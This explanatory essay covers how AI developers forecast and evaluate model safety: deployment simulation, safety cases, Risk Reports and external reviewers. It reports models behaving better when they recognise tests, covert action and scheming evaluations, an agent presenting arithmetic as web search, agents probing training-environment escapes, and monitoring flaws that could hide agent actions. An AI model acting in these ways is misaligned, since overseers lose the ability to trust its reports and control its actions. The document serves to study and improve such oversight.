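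In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, tracking 20 kinds of misbehaviour. For GPT-5.4, they committed to their predictions before looking at the real rates, although the predictions included an improvement to the method made after the model's release. They tested the earlier releases retrospectively.

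The forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5. Where a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 comparable cases. Tests built from prompts that had caused trouble before were right in 7 of 13, hardly better than chance. Such prompts are useful for finding faults, but scores on them are a poor guide to how often a fault will occur.

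The simulation did less well against the much simpler forecast that each rate would stay the same as under the previous model. It was closer for only 11 of the 20 kinds in GPT-5.4, and the researchers found no statistical support for their hypothesis that it would be more accurate overall. The rate changed substantially in 11 cases, and the simulation was closer in 8 of them. Developers most need to know about these substantial changes, but nobody can tell before release which rates will change that much.

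The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while presenting this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the true figure was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Most of the error came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one. With a perfect copy of the environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. In retrospect, the same method would have discovered calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to do it. This supports the audit, although the evidence comes from only one behaviour, and a fairly common one.

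For the office agent, the study's exclusions matter as much as its results. It excluded business accounts and conversations with file attachments, and it simulated only one reply at a time. Testing an agent also requires tools for it to use, and giving an untested model a live mail server could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues addressed this with 120,000 records of coding work by OpenAI's own staff. A second model simulated the tools, with access to the original record, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only connections. Another model then judged which runs were real. It mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6 per cent of the time when the simulator had none of these resources, and 49.5 per cent when it had all of them. Guessing would give about 50 per cent. A similar simulator for mail and files seems possible, but its developer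 would have to show that it was equally convincing.

Outsiders can use a less accurate version of the method. Its average error was a factor of 2.44 using 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's recent data.

OpenAI does not expect the method to measure failures that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million sessions has about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a million replays, yet the office agent would produce one every ten days on average. A developer could combine the two methods by taking realistic requests from past sessions, sampling many replies to each and extending the line as Jones and colleagues do. The forecast would still cover only failures that somebody knew how to recognise.

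### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its results will overstate how well it ordinarily behaves, and more tests of the same kind will not correct this. Suppose the office agent recognises 90 per cent of its tests and behaves perfectly in those. Only 300 of the 3,000 clean sessions are then evidence of its ordinary behaviour, and the upper bound on failures rises from 1,000 a day to 10,000.

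In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported that a model's awareness of being tested had grown during training. They gave one of OpenAI's reasoning models tasks in which it could act covertly, for example by withholding relevant information. The model mentioned being tested in its written reasoning more often at a later stage of training than at an earlier one. They also found evidence that this awareness reduced covert behaviour, so part of a good score could come from the model noticing the test.

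Williams and colleagues later measured awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether a session was a test, searched the model's reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment, and searched it for any reasoning about oversight, which they call metagaming.

| Sessions | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight |
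|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment Simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding test | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

The first column measures how well the model can recognise a test when asked. The model relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions, and a model at work may never consider whether it is being tested. The other columns are closer to what a developer needs to know, but they miss cases where the model recognised a test without writing that down. The low figures for simulated use are still encouraging, and they give the office agent's developer a good reason to test with real past sessions instead of invented ones.

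### What a test report has to state

"The April update passed 10,000 tests" is of little use to anyone deciding on its release. A usable report might contain the following.

| Part | Example for the April update |
|---|---|
| Sample | 10,000 sessions, one from each of 10,000 customers, picked at random from March's traffic. The team fixed the number in advance. Three messages went to the wrong person, and no files were deleted without permission. |
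| Conditions | The April model with the customers' own memories, a simulated mail server and all safeguards on. The grader missed 8 of 100 planted failures. |
| Effort to bring out the worst behaviour | Four testers spent two weeks on it, with the monitors off and permission to retrain the model. They caused two unauthorised deletions. |
| Not tested | Memories more than six months old, firms with over 1,000 staff, and sessions longer than an hour. |

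A reader can use these details to estimate how many messages would be misdirected. Three failures in 10,000 sessions suggest 300 a day, with an upper bound of about 775 before any allowance for failures the grader missed. The reader needs the number of customers to tell whether the sessions were independent, and the list of safeguards to tell whether the model behaved well or a filter caught its mistakes.

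The testers' effort matters most when they find nothing, because a clean result after one afternoon is much weaker evidence than a clean result after two weeks. When they do find failures, the number found doesn't measure how often the model fails in ordinary use. As Jones and colleagues point out, a deliberate search can turn up behaviour too rare ever to occur in practice, and it can also miss behaviour by looking in the wrong place. The two deletions in the example prove that the April model can delete files without permission. The 10,000 ordinary sessions put an upper bound of about 3 in 10,000 on how often it does so, again before allowing for the grader's misses.

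Teams are most tempted to leave out the last row. The developer wanted to sell the agent to firms with up to 5,000 staff and let it keep memories for a year, so every gap in the example, except perhaps the long sessions, falls within the intended operating conditions. The developer can test those cases, exclude them from the release, or start with so few of these customers that a failure would do little damage.

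## Writing the safety case

A test report can show that the office agent misdirected three messages in 10,000 sessions, but somebody still has to explain why that is acceptable, for which customers and for how long. A safety case presents that explanation as an argument that other people can check.

### Origins in British regulation

Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the safety case in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). The offshore oil industry followed after a disaster on Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform. On 6 July 1988, workers there started a pump without knowing that colleagues had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas escaped and exploded, and 167 people died. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, recommended requiring operators to show the regulator how they controlled major hazards. Regulations made this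 compulsory offshore in 1992, and similar rules for railways followed in 1994.

Under the older offshore rules, inspectors mostly checked whether an operator had met detailed requirements. Under a safety-case regime, the regulator sets a goal, and the operator chooses how to reach it and justifies the choice. This suits new technology, for which nobody has written good detailed rules yet. Its weakness is that the operator, who knows the system best, also has the most to gain from a favourable answer. Safety engineers call a case that only rubber-stamps a decision "paper safety", and the British military aircraft Nimrod had such a case.

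### The parts of a case

The top claim must be specific enough to test. "The office agent is safe" is too vague, so the claim specifies a version, a group of users and a level of risk. The context records the operating conditions, the definitions and the safeguards that must be switched on. Sub-claims support the top claim, and evidence such as test results or a list of permissions supports the sub-claims.

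Engineers often draw a safety case as a diagram. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s, claims are "goals" in rectangles. A parallelogram holds the strategy for dividing a goal into smaller ones, and a circle holds a "solution", a reference to a piece of evidence. Context goes in a rounded box at the side. Feakins and colleagues report that by 2014 about three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in this notation.

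The claims, arguments, evidence (CAE) form, which came from the London consultancy Adelard, puts an explicit argument between each claim and its evidence. Suppose the claim is that the office agent cannot erase the backup copies of a file, and the evidence is a list of the agent's permissions. The argument is that the backup store carries out an erase command only if it comes from an account with a certain permission, which the agent's account lacks. Without this argument, a reader would have to guess how the list supports the claim.

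A defeater is a reason to doubt some part of the case. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, sort defeaters by what they attack. If the agent has erased a backup, that contradicts the claim. If the list of permissions is out of date, that undermines the evidence. If the list is correct but the agent can borrow an administrator's account, the conclusion doesn't follow.

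### A case for the office agent

Suppose the developer writes a case for the May update. The top claim is that the May version is safe enough for firms with up to 1,000 staff, in sessions of up to an hour and with memories up to six months old, until the June version replaces it. These limits match what the team has tested.

The context includes the three losses from the hazard analysis: leaked secrets, lost money or legal rights, and lost work. The team's strategy is to argue one sub-claim for each loss and a fourth for anything it has not foreseen.

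| Sub-claim | Evidence | Why the evidence supports it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. At most 3 in 100,000 outside messages leak a confidential file | In a replay of one million past messages, the agent attached a wrong file 100 times. Users missed one in ten of the wrong files planted in an exercise. | A leak needs both mistakes, so the expected rate is 1 in 100,000 |
| 2. The agent fails to warn users about an unsent message in at most 1 in 1,000 cases with a deadline | It gave a warning in all 3,000 simulated cases | The rule of three, if the simulated deadlines resemble real ones |
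| 3. Customers can recover their work if the agent deletes a file | The file store keeps deleted files for 30 days, and the agent has no permission to erase them | The protection does not depend on how the model behaves |
| 4. If an unforeseen fault appears, the team can detect it and restore the April version within four hours | Monitors caught 18 of 20 planted faults within an hour, and a trial rollback took 40 minutes | Real faults should be about as easy to detect as planted ones |

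A reviewer doubts the evidence for the first sub-claim, because the planted files were obviously wrong and the agent's own mistakes may be harder to spot. If users miss half of the agent's mistakes, the rate is 5 in 100,000 and the sub-claim is false. The team repeats the exercise with files the agent itself has confused, and users miss one in five. The expected rate rises to 2 in 100,000, which is closer to the limit but still within it.

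A tester then finds a defeater for the third sub-claim. She gets the agent to save a blank sheet over a customer's accounts. The store has kept no copy because no file was deleted, so the accounts are lost. The team changes the store to keep every earlier version for 30 days, repeats the test and recovers the accounts. The case improved the product here because the team had to compare the sub-claim with the loss it was meant to prevent.

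The residual risk is what remains after these answers. At 200,000 outside messages a day, about four confidential files would still leak daily. A customer could lose work if nobody noticed the damage for 30 days, and an unforeseen fault could run for four hours, or about 167,000 sessions. Somebody with the authority to accept these risks must do so by name. In British practice, that person must first reduce them until they are "as low as reasonably practicable", which means that the burden of reducing them further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If holding each message for ten minutes would halve the leaks and add little burden, the developer cannot simply accept four a day.

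### How one weak inference limits the whole

The fourth sub-claim has a problem that more of the same evidence cannot solve. The team planted faults it had thought of, but the sub-claim is about faults it has not thought of. Suppose a reviewer is 99 per cent confident in each of the first three sub-claims and 70 per cent confident in the fourth. The top claim needs all four, so her confidence in it cannot exceed 70 per cent. If her doubts never coincide, it is as low as

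1 − (0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.30) = 0.67, or 67 per cent

Raising the first three to 99.9 per cent would lift the lower figure only to 69.7 per cent. Replaying another million messages would therefore make the case much longer but add almost no confidence. The team would do better to ask outsiders to plant the faults, or to start with so few customers that a fault undetected for four hours would do little harm. The percentages are rough judgements, but they are good enough for deciding how to spend the next week of work.

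### Arguments for frontier models

Most safety cases for frontier models rely on one or more of three arguments, which Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, call inability, control and trustworthiness. They add a fourth for future use, in which people defer to the judgement of AI advisers that have earned their trust.

An inability argument claims that the model could not cause the harm even if it or its user tried. If a model fails at most of the steps needed to make a pathogen, for example, the developer needs few other safeguards against that use. This is the easiest argument to test, but it holds only for the model tested, with the tools and effort the testers used. It may not hold for the next model, which developers are trying to make more capable. OpenAI could no longer rely on it for Astra's cyber abilities once the company said it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached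 the Critical level. Outsiders may also disagree with the developer about when the argument stopped holding. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

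Once a model may be able to cause the harm, the developer can argue that safeguards would stop it. This argument also weakens as models become more capable, but more slowly, because the developer can strengthen the safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company had teams of its strongest models try to break out of its isolated training environments. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that before training resumed in October, these agents found several unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used data-compression tool. OpenAI fixed the flaws it had found in its own environments. The exercise is good evidence about those models, but a later, more capable model might find a way out that they missed.

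In the trust argument, the developer accepts that the model could cause harm and get past the safeguards, but claims that it would not try. In November 2026, Apollo Research agreed to assess four such claims at OpenAI. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, lists them: training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, models have not attempted it in internal use, and any reasoning behind it would be detectable. The last claim matters most because, if a model could plan subversion without leaving a trace, clean tests and a clean record of internal use would be much weaker evidence.

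### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic has gone furthest among AI developers in publishing arguments of this kind. Its trial run was *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which put the risk from unauthorised actions by the company's models at "very low, but not fully negligible". Version 3 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* then required regular Risk Reports. The company publishes them online with some redactions and aims to have outsiders review them.

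The August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* covers models that existed on 15 July. According to *making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the most capable was "Model 2", which only the company's staff could use. The report's section on misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, rests on eight claims and combines all three kinds of argument. The first claim, about inability, is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they could use covertly. The next three concern how far anyone can trust the models, and the two after that concern safeguards. The seventh is that the company has considered enough of the ways harm could arise, and the eighth is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low.

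The argument depends heavily on the third claim, that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that runs through its behaviour and is unknown to Anthropic. If such misalignment did exist, safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe, according to the sixth claim. Anthropic supports the third claim with four arguments, based on its experience with earlier models, its experiments with deliberately harmful training, the training of the current models and its tests of their alignment. Anthropic claims no more than "unlikely" on the basis of any one of these arguments.

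Several moderate arguments can add up to a strong one, but they can also share a weakness, as the office agent's safeguards can. If models hid their aims, Anthropic could be misled by both its experience with earlier models and its tests of current ones, because both would look reassuring. One limitation Anthropic lists is that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

The reports also contain unflattering admissions. In the report on Mythos Preview, an earlier model, Anthropic judged the overall risk to be very low but higher than before. It had found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security, and wrote that this standard of rigour would be "insufficient for more capable future models".

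### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

A Risk Report covers models that already exist. On 28 September 2026, eight days after an agent in training had reached an outside chatbot, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to make their argument earlier, by producing "structured safety documentation" before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. This is a weaker requirement than a safety case. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that anyone can yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour.

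The documentation would cover how training shapes the model's behaviour, how the environment contains it and how monitors watch it. The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* mentions guidelines for keeping records of agents' actions in storage that nobody can alter, and for preventing automated graders from seeing a model's written reasoning, so that training does not teach it to disguise that reasoning. According to 卜's Wallstreetcn report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone who did not help write the case must write a dissent that looks for flaws in it, and the training team must reply. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the case, the company must start a plan for pausing every run that depends on it.

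The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomed the list but did not think that completing it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. The objection bears on the fourth sub-claim of the office agent's case, because a developer can finish every item on a list without having an argument that the list is long enough. OpenAI resumed training its most capable models on 1 October, three days after publishing guidelines that it was still putting into practice. By 18 November it was describing safety cases as a process it had introduced.

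### Waymo's case and its crash record

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, offers an example of a safety case for a system whose success can be measured in the real world. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023), by Favarò and colleagues at Waymo, describes the company's approach but doesn't give the full case with all its evidence. The top claim is the "absence of unreasonable risk". Under that claim, the paper divides hazards into those in the vehicle's hardware and software, those in how it drives, and those in running the service. Favarò and colleagues want confidence to grow in stages, from predictions before a release to observations afterwards.

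Those observations are public. Kusano and colleagues (2025), also at Waymo, compared crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers in the same areas. The driverless cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death, and 92 per cent fewer that injured pedestrians. Waymo later reported on its website about 90 per cent fewer serious crashes over 127 million miles, up to September 2025.

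Waymo's record over 127 million miles is strong evidence about injuries but weak evidence about deaths. At the national rate, human drivers would have caused between one and two deaths over that distance. By the rule of three, it would take 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that Waymo's rate is lower. The average can also hide a particular fault. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because cars had driven past school buses that had stopped for children.

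Even so, a reader can check Waymo's central prediction against crash reports and a human benchmark. No such benchmark exists for the catastrophes in Anthropic's reports, and a year without a catastrophe is weak evidence about a risk that should be tiny in any given year. The AI cases therefore depend much more on the quality of their reasoning.

### What AI safety cases have left out

Feakins and colleagues argue that AI researchers have borrowed the safety case's name and reputation without much of its method. Their main complaint is that many AI safety cases begin only once the model is finished, and in effect rest on the developer's tests having found nothing wrong. An aircraft engine is safe to use, they write, because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and tests such as firing birds into it are only one step in the argument.

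They also find mistakes in how the cases are built. One published case that a model lacks cyber abilities attaches evidence directly to a claim, with no argument linking them. Clymer and colleagues count a harm as catastrophic if it involves billions of dollars or thousands of deaths. A badly specified goal can do damage at any scale, so Feakins and colleagues ask when it would become a hazard under that definition. Their own outline, in GSN, starts from the claim that a frontier system does not lead to catastrophic impact. It requires controls during development, at deployment and afterwards for each of two hazards: a model that deceives its developers and one that helps to make weapons.

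All three authors work at York, where GSN began, so they have some attachment to the traditional form. Their criticism also fits some of its targets better than others. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) asks developers to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy. OpenAI's September guidelines cover training but not deployment, which is the opposite of the gap the authors describe.

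People who prefer lighter forms have practical reasons. Researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute have published "sketches" and "templates", which can show what evidence is missing long before anyone could complete a full case. According to Feakins and colleagues, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, thinks that safety cases have bad effects on how people reason, and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. They reply that the purpose of a proper safety case is to gather evidence about risk from the start of development.

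The comparison with engines is limited, though, because a developer often cannot predict how a change to the training data will affect a model, whereas an engineer can predict fairly well how a thicker fan blade will behave when a bird hits it. A safety case for a model therefore has to rely more on tests than one for an engine does. A short case that marks its gaps is better than a long one that hides them. But the developer of a lighter case still has to write down the inferences, because they were the weakest part of the office agent's case, and test results alone would not have shown that weakness.

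### Keeping the case up to date

Safety engineers expect a safety case to last from the first design until the system goes out of use. Operators of British offshore platforms must review theirs thoroughly at least every five years, and nuclear operators carry out a major review about every ten. Both must also revise the case when they make an important change. The office agent would have 60 versions in five years, so its developer needs a quicker way to find which parts of the case an update affects.

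*Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan et al., 2024) proposes linking the claims in a safety case to measurements that continue after release, so that a change in the measurements prompts a review. The office agent's assumption register already does part of this. The team can add the version that each piece of evidence came from and the changes that would invalidate that evidence.

When the June model arrives, the team has to repeat the message replay, the simulated deadlines and the planted faults, because their results depend on the model. It must also repeat the trial rollback, from June to May. The team can reuse the evidence about the file store unless somebody has changed the store or the agent's permissions.

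The case can also fail between updates. Suppose that in mid-May, users miss one wrong file in three in the monthly exercise. The expected leak rate is now 3.3 in 100,000, above the limit of 3, so the first sub-claim is false and therefore the top claim is too, even though the model has not changed since the start of the month. The developer has to add a safeguard, narrow the release or withdraw the version. It cannot instead raise the limit until June.

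## Having the case challenged

The office agent's developer wrote the safety case for the May update, chose its evidence and decided when each doubt had an adequate answer. An honest team can still miss a serious flaw, because people who build an argument usually believe it already. In one well-documented example, a British military aircraft caught fire in flight the year after engineers and officials finished its safety case.

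### The loss of Nimrod XV230

The Nimrod was a patrol aircraft that the Royal Air Force had flown since 1969. On 2 September 2006, one Nimrod, XV230, was supporting NATO ground troops over southern Afghanistan. Minutes after it refuelled in mid-air, a fire broke out near the right wing. The crew headed for Kandahar airfield, but the aircraft exploded before reaching it, killing all 14 people on board.

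Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the government's inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that escaped fuel had probably caught fire on a duct carrying very hot air from the engines. Engineers had created the danger decades earlier, when they extended the ducting about ten years after the aircraft entered service and later added in-flight refuelling equipment. They did not recognise the risk of combining the two.

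The safety case should have revealed it. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did most of the analysis, a team at the Ministry of Defence completed it in 2005, and the defence technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave called the result "a lamentable job from start to finish". Most of the people involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for some 30 years, and they treated the work as paperwork. BAE left the hot duct and many other hazards unresolved, with 40 per cent of all hazards "open" and 30 per cent "unclassified", but at handover meetings in 2004 it gave the impression that it had finished.

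The ministry's team then rated the remaining hazards itself. It judged a fire at the duct improbable and therefore "tolerable", for reasons that Haddon-Cave found plainly inadequate. QinetiQ supported the sign-off without having read BAE's reports. In November 2004 a hot-air duct had burst on another Nimrod, but the team did not reopen the rating.

The 30 years of flying were weaker evidence than they seemed, because the original aircraft could not refuel in the air. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have found the danger and prevented the accident. He proposed keeping safety cases, but calling them "risk cases" and making them short enough for the people who operate the aircraft to use.

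### Confirmation bias and the search for defeaters

Leveson, an engineer who helped develop STPA, argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that being asked to show that a system is safe leads people to look for evidence that it is. Psychologists call this confirmation bias. In a 1960 experiment, Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 obeyed a rule and let them test other sets of three. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order, but many people tested only sets that fitted their first guess, such as 8, 10, 12, and then confidently announced a wrong rule.

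Leveson wants engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe, as they do in a hazard analysis. Supporters of safety cases reply that a case can include this attempt. Under Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's Assurance 2.0 method, the people writing a case must look for defeaters, which are reasons the case might be wrong, and keep working until no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion.

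This answers much of Leveson's objection, but how well the duty works depends on who carries it out. An author can list several weak defeaters, refute them and become more confident. The office agent's team discovered that a blank sheet could overwrite a customer's accounts when a tester tried to lose the file. Someone who did not write the case, and who loses nothing if it fails, is more likely to look for failures in this way.

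### A review of the office agent's case

Before reading the argument, reviewers should establish which decision it supports. For the office agent, the decision is whether to move firms with up to 1,000 staff to the May version or keep them on the April version. Reviewers should also write down which model, memories, tools, safeguards and users the case covers. Otherwise the developer can dismiss a criticism by saying it falls outside the case.

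They then go through the inferences one at a time and ask whether the evidence could be true and the claim false. The claim that at most 3 in 100,000 outside messages leak a file depends on an exercise in which users missed one wrong file in five. Suppose the team planted only 50 files and users missed 10. With a sample that small, the 95 per cent upper bound on the share they miss is about 32 per cent, and the leak rate could be 3.2 in 100,000. If the team plants 200 files and users miss 40, the upper bound falls to about 25 per cent, which keeps the leak rate below 3 in 100,000.

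Reviewers also need to look for evidence against the claim, preferably before the developer's evidence has shaped their expectations. The agent warned users in all 3,000 simulated cases with a deadline, but suppose every message stated the deadline as a date. A reviewer tries 50 contracts in which the agent has to work out the date, for example from "60 days before renewal", and it misses six of the deadlines. The claim that it misses at most 1 in 1,000 is then false for such contracts.

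Reviewers don't have time to repeat every test, so they choose those that could reverse the decision. Suppose the developer's monitors caught 18 of 20 faults that the developer had planted. The reviewers then plant 20 of their own without announcing when. If the monitors catch only 11, the developer can no longer claim that it would find and undo an unforeseen fault within four hours.

If one reviewer out of six still objects, the report should include her reasons in her own words, with the developer's reply. She may be the only one who understands mail servers, and readers couldn't tell that from a vote of five to one.

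The last task is to check the repairs on the version that customers will receive. For the overwritten accounts, a reviewer would repeat the tester's steps and then try similar ones, such as renaming the file first. If the developer repaired a fault by retraining the model, the reviewers also have to rerun the decisive tests.

### The review of Google DeepMind's scheming case

In 2025 Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case claiming that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm through scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. They argued that a model would need both situational awareness (an understanding of what it is and where it is running) and stealth equal to that of the most skilled people. They gave the model tasks meant to measure each ability and judged that it fell short.

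*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of this case by six outsiders, who used Assurance 2.0 and each worked about one day a week for three months. They read the case separately before discussing it, analysed for themselves how harm could arise, and wrote three counter-cases against its central steps. DeepMind clarified the top claim beforehand and could comment on a draft, but had no continuing exchange with the reviewers.

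Many of the problems were in the case's scope. The case did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers chose their own threshold, which included losses above $1 billion from a single incident. They could not tell whether "the AI model" included memory and tools, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or a company of about 185,000 employees. The case also did not specify what would make it invalid, even though it relied on the model lacking some abilities that developers try to improve.

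The inferences also had gaps. DeepMind had argued that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to cause it. The reviewers cited two accidents as counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million within 45 minutes because of faulty code. The Knight Capital loss is below the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm, but CrowdStrike is a good counterexample because an ordinary mistake with privileged access caused the damage.

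The reviewers thought the test results moderately supported the claim that Gemini did badly on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked these abilities in real use. Nobody had shown that the model was performing as well as it could. DeepMind had listed several defeaters itself, but it did not estimate the risk they left or explain why that risk was acceptable.

The reviewers could not establish whether the case played any part in the decision to deploy Gemini 2.5 or was only exploratory research. They judged it by the standard for a deployment decision, which is harsh for a research paper, and they attribute the gaps they found to the state of the field rather than to DeepMind alone. The gaps are serious if DeepMind relied on the case, but if it did not, the public has learned little about the reasoning that did support the release. The reviewers could criticise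 the argument in such detail only because DeepMind had published it, and most developers have not published such arguments.

One round of this review took about four person-months, and the office agent's developer would have released three new versions in the same period. The developer could have outsiders review the structure of the case once a year, and each month review only the claims that the new model affects.

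### Whether the decision-maker understands the case

QinetiQ's sign-off shows that a signature is poor evidence that anyone has understood a safety case. People used to have to understand a system to write a safety case for it, but a language model can now produce a coherent case for people who don't. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposed in August that the person taking the decision should have to demonstrate understanding.

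The decision-maker would write a personal statement, in effect a small safety case whose top claim is that she understands enough to decide. It covers the decision, how she has framed it, the system in its surroundings and the safety argument. For each of these, she must be able to explain, reason, predict, challenge and revise. She also lists what she does not understand and whether it matters. A separate document explains why the underlying argument is good enough, including which of its simplifications are "true enough" for this decision.

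An examiner could ask the person releasing the office agent what happens if users start to miss one in three wrong files. The case would then no longer support the release, but someone who had read only the summary would probably not know that.

The proposal is at an early stage. Barrett and colleagues applied it to an imaginary robotics company that wants an AI agent to write its code, and found that trying to explain the system led them to change its design. Nobody has yet taken the tests of understanding they devised. The statement could become another form to fill in, especially if the same language model drafts it, so an oral examination by an outsider seems more promising than another document.

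### Time, access, pay and the right to publish

How much outsiders can discover depends partly on how long they have. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, that some testers of OpenAI's upcoming model o3 had less than a week, whereas GPT-4's testers were given six months. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. Automation speeds up known tests but helps less with finding what those tests miss.

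Even six months may be too late if testers see only the finished model. Apollo Research points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that a model can do serious damage inside the company long before its release, and that much of the risk depends on the procedures for using it, such as whether monitors cover every use. Testers who see only the model cannot judge those procedures.

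METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit organisation that studies how to control AI systems, had deeper access when they reviewed OpenAI's monitoring between 21 July and 11 August 2026. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, each sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site, and the devices they used never left the building. The researchers found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have kept hundreds of an agent's actions from being monitored and another that could have let OpenAI's coding agents act with all of a user's permissions. Someone testing only a finished model would probably not have found these flaws.

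When METR and Redwood published their results on 22 October, OpenAI told them it had repaired every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. OpenAI may well be right, but AECL was also confident about the switch it had modified on the Therac-25. The public also has few details to judge by. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the two organisations had agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact that summary and prevent them from disclosing that it had done so.

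METR has worked on better terms elsewhere. It was able to state in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. In METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers list the private material they saw, including five passages missing from the public version of Anthropic's report, and try to mark each conclusion that relied on it. Readers still cannot check that material, but they know where they are relying on METR's account.

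A reviewer's income can also influence the verdict. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires that evaluators hold no equity in the company they assess. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, went further and accepted no payment for its work at OpenAI beyond computing, equipment and temporary workspace. Even an unpaid reviewer who hopes to be invited back has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer.

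### The embedded evaluators promised in September 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same, with "employee-like access". Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that the promise might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings did not affect decisions. OpenAI had already set out its own conditions, including time to fix problems before evaluators published them, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*.

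On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations with narrower tasks.

| Assessor | What it examines | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could work covertly against their developers | Six people for four months. They may publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI confirms it or they can establish it independently. |
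| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run, but it had proposed a broader survey. |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December. It may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | The main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. |

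In a statement quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said that assessors would receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code and training data. That is much more than outsiders usually get, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to staff. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee whom the company has not approved in advance.

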